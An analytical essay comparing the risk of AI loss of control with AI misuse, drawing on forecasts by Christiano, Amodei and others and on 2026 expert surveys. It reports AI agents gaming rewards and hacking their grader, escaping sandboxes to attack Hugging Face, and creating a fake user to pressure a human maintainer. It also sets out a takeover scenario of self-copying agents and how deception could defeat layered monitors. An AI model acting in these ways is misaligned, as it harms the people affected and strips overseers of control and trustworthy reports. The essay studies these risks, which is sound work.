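Even if very capable systems arrive soon, LeCun thinks engineers can build them to be safe. In a statement reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), he proposes "objective-driven AI", in which people give the system a goal and guardrails. The system uses its model of the world to predict what each possible plan would do, rules out the plans that break a guardrail, and carries out the best of the rest. It therefore cannot choose a plan that breaks the rules, whereas developers of language models train a system to behave well and hope that it continues to do so.

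LeCun calls language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. So his confidence about control applies to a kind of system he hopes to build, not to the ones most of the industry is building now.

His design also has a well-known difficulty. A machine that must do exactly what its goal specifies is dangerous if someone specifies the goal badly. Brookings describes a boat-racing game in which developers rewarded an agent for points, and the agent went around in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Guardrails help only if engineers can define harm in terms the machine can calculate and the machine's predictions are right, because a plan it wrongly predicts to be harmless will pass every check.

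Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this worry. They call the pursuit of a single objective over a long period "notorious" for producing misalignment, though they expect agents built this way to be more useless than dangerous in the real world. Two of the best-known arguments that humans can keep control of AI therefore disagree about whether a fixed objective is a good basis for that control.

LeCun compares the problem to airplane safety and believes that major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers do their work properly. Flying became very safe over many decades as investigators learned from crashes, but a severe loss of control might leave the world unable to learn from it.

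### Restricting what AI can reach

Narayanan and Kapoor rely for safety less on an AI system's goals than on limits to what people allow it to do. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it takes the order literally, it may run red lights or steal the paperclips, and the owner will switch it off and have it redesigned. Nobody would then put the same system in charge of a factory. An AI system has to do well at less important decisions before people trust it with important ones, so one that lacks common sense should fail long before it can do great damage.

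The obvious problem is that a system could pretend to be safe until it has enough power to act otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but call it "a mere engineering problem." Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which a model cannot do to them, and can use other AI systems to help detect deception. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on detection methods improving at least as fast as models get better at deceiving.

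They prefer methods from computer security and safety engineering to having a person approve every action, which would either make AI useless or lead the person to approve actions without checking them. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Designers can also make its actions reversible and use simpler, more reliable systems to monitor the complicated ones.

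Several imperfect safeguards can be very strong together, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. But one in ten gets through if the same trick defeats all four, which might happen if the system can tell when it is being watched.

Companies also need a reason to install these safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will usually provide one, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Uber was careless and was forced to sell its self-driving unit. But customers and regulators did little about the harms of social media, because it was hard to prove which ones the companies' algorithms had caused. An AI developer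 whose agent quietly gains access to other people's computers could lose business as Uber did or avoid consequences as the social media companies did, depending on whether anyone notices.

If safeguards on the AI system fail, other defenses can still limit the damage. Better computer security and protected power grids work against a hostile AI system as well as a hostile person, and they don't depend on solving alignment first. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that search for software flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers have been freely available for years, and defenders made them a standard tool. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on this sort of preparation is "underwhelming." They show that society could become much harder to harm, but they are not especially confident that it will.

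Narayanan and Kapoor do not offer a probability either. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements removed the uncertainty. The comparison supports more research, but a speculative risk is not necessarily small. Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about what people will do with AI, including terrorism and cyberwarfare. Their ranking reflects which dangers they consider well founded, and is little guide to which would come first if both are real.

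Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes LeCun as saying that any estimate is a wild guess, but that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust."

### Warnings from smaller failures

The last reason for confidence is that a takeover would not happen suddenly. LeCun told TIME in 2024 that it was "preposterous" to imagine people switching on a gigantic computer that takes over the world a minute later. He expected systems to grow more powerful over a long period, with engineers fixing problems as they appeared.

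After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reported its own cases within days, and Meta reported a similar one in early August. LeCun disagreed with the many people who saw these incidents as early signs of loss of control. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do." The companies had meant to keep the agents in sandboxes (closed test environments), but he said these were "leaky and horribly designed" and called the incidents "totally preventable." Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

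Other skeptics objected to the language people were using. Archer and Suhendra (2026) take the position stated in the title of their October essay, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, but add that the systems still pose risks. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) considers the panic about rogue synthetic minds as misguided as the utopian hype about AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected an extinction warning from a former Anthropic researcher, which some AI scientists supported.

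The facts partly support the skeptics, because people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, according to ABC News. The incidents therefore do not show that models can defeat a developer's full set of defenses. But an agent can do exactly what someone asked and still cause a loss of control, as Russell's imaginary cancer machine does. The worry about badly specified goals has always been that a system will pursue a legitimate task by means that nobody wanted.

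The incidents support the early-warning argument in one respect, because people discovered them before anything much worse happened. But such warnings come only from detected failures, so a system that hid its behavior well would produce fewer. They also help only if companies correct the cause before they build something more capable.

LeCun's explanation makes that second limit look serious, because he says many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had made the same complaint that week, calling it one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world." LeCun has a commercial interest in criticizing the companies that build language models, but in this case an employee of one of those companies agrees with him. If he is right that competent engineers could have prevented all of this, the chance of a worse failure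 depends on how soon the laboratories become competent.

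## The case that loss of control is as near or nearer

Most people who think loss of control is near could accept LeCun's point that competent engineers might prevent it, but they doubt that AI companies will become competent in time. Their argument depends on several claims all being true, and its urgency comes mostly from one of them, that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Carlsmith's six premises

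The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), several years before the incidents of 2026. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what gaining power would do for them. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

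| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
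| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to put very little weight on the exact numbers. That caution was justified, because the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

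Multiplying six probabilities usually gives a small number, even when each looks high. Every premise would need a probability of about 89% to reach a 50% chance of catastrophe, and about 98% to reach a 90% chance. Carlsmith recognized that this could mislead, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more steps can artificially lower the total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. But he thought the total could also be too high, because the scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about it.

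Carlsmith's argument does not depend on fast progress. But if powerful systems arrive soon and everybody wants to build them, his first two premises become certain, and his 2021 probabilities for the other four put the risk at 9.9%, roughly double his original estimate. Anyone who expects a 50% chance of takeover must also be more pessimistic than Carlsmith was about aligning the systems, or about stopping them once they misbehave.

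Early arrival is a reason for some of that pessimism. When Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that alignment would be so much harder, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on it. He also thought that early failures, such as systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements before anything worse happened. Faster AI development would leave less time for both alignment research and these responses.

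### How speed changes the argument

The version that people defend in 2026 puts speed first:

- AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI, so progress accelerates.
- AI systems soon exceed people at most of the tasks that bring power.
- Training rewards the systems for high scores, which is different from doing what people intended.
- Tests cannot reliably show how a system will behave once it is powerful enough to disobey successfully.
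- Companies and countries use the systems anyway, because they are afraid of falling behind.

If AI does not speed up research much, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect loss of control soon. Its other claims could still be true decades later, but misuse would be the nearer danger in most senses of "nearer".

If AI improves quickly but does not exceed people at strategy, a misaligned system might do a great deal of damage, but people could probably still stop it. Loss of control would then look like a severe version of the 2026 security incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this outcome in their predictions about persuasion and forecasting.

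Developers can reward a model for answers that score well, but they cannot directly reward it for having the right aims, because graders can't see them. The model may therefore learn to be helpful, or it may only learn to look helpful. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used in a lecture. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second, fake user to argue that the request was reasonable. If training reliably gave AI systems the aims people intended, they would be dangerous mainly in the hands of people with bad intentions, and misuse would clearly be the main concern.

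If training stayed flawed, developers would need tests to identify dangerous systems so that they could avoid using them. But a patient disloyal system would give the same test results as a loyal one for as long as disobedience was bound to fail. Once disobedience could succeed, the first test the system failed might itself be the catastrophe. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%.

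A dangerous system does harm only if someone runs it, and competition pushes developers to do so. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to start using risky systems and the others to follow. An agreement to hold back would defeat this step of the argument, but it would have to cover internal use as well as public releases. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still in internal testing, so a company could lose control of a system it had never released.

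### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano has given the most prominent dates and numbers for this argument. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of irreversible loss of control to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

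In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do now. Even Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Nobody need die in a takeover, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would. His figures therefore estimate the chance of a takeover, not of human extinction.

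A week later, Christiano said in an interview that he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the risk of a takeover in the next 6 to 12 months, and Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year." His forecasts have different conditions, which are easy to overlook.

| Event | Period | Probability | Condition |
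|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1 year | About 10% | None stated |
| AI takeover | 1 year | "Significantly more" than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead, without precautions that would slow them much |
| AI takeover | 3 years | About 50% | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Superintelligence | 1 year | About one in three | Development does not slow |

News reports have been imprecise about the three-year figure in particular. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) says the odds apply if AI labs fail to "take proactive steps". That is looser than Christiano's own condition, which Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes as "the most rapid trajectory". A company could take several proactive steps and still move quite fast. Wilkins also applies the near-50% odds to the next year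 or so, while Wells reports them as a three-year figure. Christiano hopes that governments will slow development and that the true risk is lower. Even then, he calls the risk exceptionally high, but he gives no number.

The figures are reasonably consistent with each other. An even chance over three years amounts to about 21% a year if the yearly risk is constant, which fits "significantly more" than 10% in the first year. The figures also imply a bleak view of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving, then a 10% risk of takeover means that about three in ten of those arrivals lead to one before the year is over. Carlsmith's numbers gave one in ten over a period of decades.

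Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes the scenario behind the forecasts. It begins with something like the Hugging Face incident, but involves far more capable agents working inside an AI company. The agents gain effective control of the company and copy themselves out of its computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government. Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain, but thinks all of this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months.

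The scenario depends most heavily on automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that his main very short-term worry is that AI development is increasingly automated, which quickly increases both the amount and quality of the work that goes into it. He also doubts that the companies' risk assessment is mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

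He also does not think a company could safely build a very powerful system and then hold it back, because someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take at least some months and perhaps 6 to 12. He admits that few people share this view.

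In this argument, weak security connects the two dangers. It would help a thief who wanted to misuse a model, and it would also discourage a cautious company from slowing down to keep control of its own.

Christiano used to expect slower progress. In 2023 Patel described Christiano's timelines for advanced AI as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The milestone may not have been exactly the same, but going from 15% in about seven years to one in three within a single year is a huge change. Constantin reports two of the reasons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Both are good evidence that AI is getting much better at problems with checkable answers, but they provide little evidence about whether a very capable system would try to take over.

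### Hinton and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, also thinks the danger could arise without anyone intending it. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that an AI system pursuing a goal "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This is the instrumental convergence argument that Thorstad criticizes, and his distinction between finding power useful and seizing it applies here too.

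Hinton's other main argument is about supervision. Field reports that at the lectures Hinton compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and said that nature has few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton also said superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

Comparisons like this are suggestive, but Carlsmith points out two weaknesses in a similar argument, that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing deliberate to shape humans, whereas people design and train AI systems.

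The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, is more pessimistic than any of these people. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write on its behalf that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction." They argue that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. In terms of Carlsmith's table, MIRI puts every premise close to 100%.

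Bensinger and colleagues use the board game Go to show how fast AI can surpass people. Within a year, programs went from never winning a match against even the worst human professionals to never losing to a professional. But Go is an unusually favorable case because a computer can easily play millions of games and the winner is always clear, while a system could not practice overthrowing a government that way.

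MIRI is more confident about the outcome than the date. In August 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Someone could accept this and still expect catastrophic misuse to come first. Hinton's estimates don't help much with timing either. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as suggesting a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential risk was more than 50%.

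### What changed Amodei's mind

In June 2026 Amodei still listed serious autonomy risks last, after cyberattacks and biological weapons, and gave no dates. By September he was calling for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons.

One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is the Hugging Face incident, in which the OpenAI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

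Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be far beyond anything AI agents have done, and hundreds of times the level at which Stix and colleagues start to count a loss of control as a national-level event. But it would be well short of an AI takeover, and below the trillion-dollar mark in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Amodei and Christiano therefore both speak of 6 to 12 months but mean quite different events, though Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing after that.

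The September essay does not retract the June ranking, and it still lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. But it gives a date within the coming year for loss of control, which had ranked somewhere behind those two. For damage on that scale, Amodei's position has moved close to the view that loss of control is as near as misuse.

His forecast assumes that AI abilities will improve much faster than alignment, and he wants to slow development so that this assumption turns out to be false. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the problems of powerful ones. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

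Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. This counts somewhat against the charge that these warnings are advertising, but the delay is short, and the proposed laws would slow Anthropic's competitors too.

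### How fast AI research is speeding up

Christiano's and Amodei's arguments both depend on the claim that AI is accelerating AI research. The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

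The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

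If loss of control requires four more years of progress at the old rate, it would take almost three years at 1.4 times that rate, two years at twice the rate, and 16 months at three times the rate. A steady doubling would therefore halve any lead that misuse has, without removing it. For a takeover to come within a year of the doubling, either the dangerous systems must already have been fairly close or the acceleration must keep growing.

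It may well keep growing. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But in another of Patel's interviews, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains why it would be hard for automated research to fit several years of progress into a much shorter time. Each advance tends to be harder than the last, and the automated researchers would have to make up for the enormous growth in computing power that those years would normally have brought. The speedup is also limited by the work AI can't yet do. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI reduces that time to nothing, their work gets only twice as fast until AI can do the other half.

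It is also uncertain how much of the present acceleration comes from AI. METR's tentative guess is about 80%, and it is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation. But new methods that people could have invented without AI's help can also speed up progress. One example is reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of these models, which brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

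Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic. But METR needs the companies' permission to do this kind of work, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in the future if it criticizes redactions.

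Anthropic seems to have publicly understated how much AI has sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that the speedup was less than a factor of two. In a version it kept private, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators.

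The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because a safety threshold depends on it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic takes the acceleration seriously enough to tell investors about it, but its statement is partly another forecast.

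### What the forecasts leave open

Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link between these tasks and broader abilities uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". This is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' report that AI-written research papers failed.

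The gap between checkable and open-ended work probably matters more for some dangers than for others. A computer can easily check whether an agent has broken into a network, so AI may keep improving quickly at hacking. Amodei's botnet mostly requires that kind of skill. Overthrowing a government also requires judging how officials, soldiers and the public will react, and a computer can't easily check those judgments. If the gap lasts, a hugely expensive loss of control could be near while a takeover is not.

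Christiano does not expect the gap to protect anyone for long. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. This is possible, but such systems don't exist yet.

No one has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers, because none has happened. Forecasters can build a track record on AI progress, and those who expected slow progress have mostly done badly. Mowshowitz says progress has been faster than even people who expected it to be fast had predicted. That is a reason to listen to Christiano on how soon very capable systems will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust him on whether they will seek power or whether people will be able to stop them.

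Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose an observer equally trusts two forecasters, one who puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at 10% and another who puts it at 0.1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 47% chance of being the better guide. The forecast about superintelligence is easier to test. If one forecaster puts the chance of it arriving within a year at one in three and another at 1%, a year without superintelligence should reduce trust in the first from 50% to about 40%, and its arrival would raise that trust to 97%. But Christiano's one in three applies only if development does not slow. If the slowdown that he and Amodei are asking for happens, a year without superintelligence will be even weaker evidence of who was right.

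## How recent surveys rank the dangers

Christiano and Amodei know AI companies from the inside, but their forecasts show little about what other specialists think. Two recent surveys cover far more opinions. In the larger one, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. It comes closest to a direct comparison of misuse with loss of control, and misuse came out slightly ahead, but by too little to be conclusive. In the other, a standing panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about AI disasters of different sizes.

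### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer the same survey several times, and between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and may change their own. The researchers held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all three.

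The experts came from 37 countries. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies. The panel also included staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk for financial firms, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The 24 risks range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by September 2030. An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe. The study's main figures are averages of these answers.

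The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

Harm counted as catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The scale covered ten types of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, which hosts the results, experts had to base their ratings on the worst type that applied, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would count as a catastrophe.

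### Weapons and cyberattacks compared with misalignment

Two of the 24 risks roughly match misuse and loss of control. "Weapons and cyberattacks" fits misuse well because it covers people who use AI to write malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm. The closest match for loss of control is misalignment, described as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Share of experts naming it a top-three concern |
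|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% | About 18% |

Saeri and colleagues state that pragmatic mitigations lower the figure for misalignment by 8 points, to 9%, which implies 17% before those mitigations. Because of rounding, the exact figure could be anywhere from about 16% to 18%. That is close to the 16.6% for competitive dynamics, the danger that AI developers or countries race each other and release unsafe systems. Misalignment was not among the five risks with the highest average severity.

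The 18% in the last column comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026). The figure deserves some caution, because the article wrongly lists fraud as the experts' top concern at 27%, a share that belongs to weapons and cyberattacks.

The 4-point difference between weapons and misalignment could easily be due to who happened to take part. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the estimate for misalignment. The interval for misalignment would be roughly 12% to 22% if answers varied about as much as they did for dangerous capabilities, which had nearly as many raters and an interval of 16.9% to 26.4%.

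On that assumption, and treating the two groups of raters as separate, the interval for the difference runs from misalignment 4 points ahead to weapons 12 points ahead. Many people probably rated both risks, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise, but the averages still don't support a confident ranking of the two. They do support some coarser distinctions. For example, weapons and cyberattacks probably rank above false information (12.8%).

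These intervals also understate the uncertainty. They show roughly how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not whether such experts are right.

With only 84 respondents, the width of the interval for weapons implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points. Probabilities can't be below zero, so some experts must have given very high figures while many gave low ones. If seven people say 5% and three say 60%, the average is 21.5%, which isn't close to anyone's estimate.

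The written comments on misalignment show this kind of split. One expert thought no existing AI tool could create its own goals. Another expected that by 2030 models would reliably finish software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, and considered a catastrophe quite likely without new precautions. A third expected many narrow systems with small misalignments, which would do real economic damage but seldom cause a catastrophe.

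Misuse has a clearer lead in the question about top concerns. Every expert could choose up to three risks from the full list, so the results don't depend on separate groups of specialists. About 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and about 18% chose misalignment. But the question was about which risks worried people most "about causing harm", and that harm didn't have to be catastrophic. Ordinary cyberattacks already do a lot of harm, so someone could choose weapons and cyberattacks without expecting a million deaths.

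On average, the experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would cut both risks by a little under half, which leaves the order of the two unchanged. Their comments on misalignment were often more pessimistic than this average. Several doubted that pragmatic mitigations would be enough, and one expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount." The study described the mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert had to imagine what governments and companies would do.

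The panel as a whole was far less worried about loss of control than Christiano is now. The panel's 17% chance over five years amounts to about 3.7% a year if the risk is constant, and it includes any misalignment that costs more than $100 billion. Christiano puts the chance of a complete AI takeover, a much worse event, at around 10% over the next year.

### Risks that fit both sides

The risk with the highest chance of catastrophe, "dangerous capabilities", spans both misuse and loss of control, so it cannot be assigned to either one. The survey's definition covers AI systems that gain abilities such as deception, weapons development, hacking or copying themselves. These abilities might cause mass harm because of malicious people, misaligned systems or a simple failure.

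Saeri and colleagues classify a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could happen through misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly fits both.

The experts' comments also mix categories of risk. One expert justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by estimating that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Most definitions would count an army's deliberate use of drones as misuse. Another expert mentioned AI that helps beginners with cyberattacks and weapons in the same sentence as systems that act more autonomously.

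This unassigned risk is about five times as large as the gap between weapons and misalignment. If about a fifth of it were loss of control that experts left out when they rated misalignment, and the rest added nothing new to misuse, the two sides would be roughly equal. If that fifth were misuse instead, misuse's lead would double. The survey doesn't show which assumption is right, and adding the percentages together would count some disasters twice.

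Power centralization causes a similar problem. A government that used AI to stay in power permanently would be a clear case of misuse, and Amodei fears that more than he fears lone attackers. But the survey's definition also covers companies that become very rich and share little of the benefit, so only part of the 18% should count as misuse.

Competitive dynamics and governance failure are more like causes of disasters than types of disaster. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe autonomous weapons. Another raised their scores for competitive dynamics after reading others' comments and deciding that racing could cause many severe accidents. The Delphi method should encourage this kind of reconsideration, but it means that a single future disaster could appear under several headings.

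### What counted as a catastrophe

The survey's top level of harm ranges from a $100 billion loss or just over a million deaths to threats to humanity's existence, so two risks with the same chance of reaching it could differ greatly in severity. If most weapons catastrophes would be expensive cyberattacks and most misalignment catastrophes would be permanent, misalignment could be the greater danger despite its lower percentage. The reverse could just as well be true, because the experts didn't say which kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

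Even one expert's idea of misalignment could cover almost the whole range of severity. The expert counted a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's database, which perhaps cost a few thousand dollars. The expert also imagined an agent deleting an aviation authority's passenger records and, at the other extreme, an AI system running laboratory experiments and accidentally making a virus that kills everyone. Most of these events would fall outside the stricter official definitions of loss of control.

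The survey also left unclear whether a catastrophe had to be a single event. It asked how much harm each risk would cause over five years, and some experts added up many small incidents. One gave no points to "minor" harm because suicides involving chatbots had already occurred. Another expected between 1 and 99 deaths from crashes involving self-driving features.

Adding up small harms makes a big difference to whether financial losses reach the threshold for catastrophe. The researchers first set that threshold at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey said this was too low, since some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers then raised it to $100 billion, but the next level down stops at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

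### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

A second survey covers more precisely defined events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

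The panel first considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The death threshold is much easier to meet than the damage threshold. One airliner crash caused by faulty AI could kill 50 people, while a $100 billion loss would be among the costliest disasters in history. So the 62% mostly shows that experts expect at least one serious accident or attack involving AI within about 25 years.

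Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Transportation accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon ranked lower. The institute's summary gives this order but no percentages for each cause.

This list also doesn't clearly rank one danger above the other. Cyberattacks usually count as misuse, but infrastructure errors are what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, which are neither misuse nor loss of control. Loss of control has no entry of its own, so forecasters who feared that an agent would break into a power company without instructions might have chosen either cyberattacks or infrastructure errors. The low thresholds also favor common accidents, and the order might be quite different for disasters that kill a million people.

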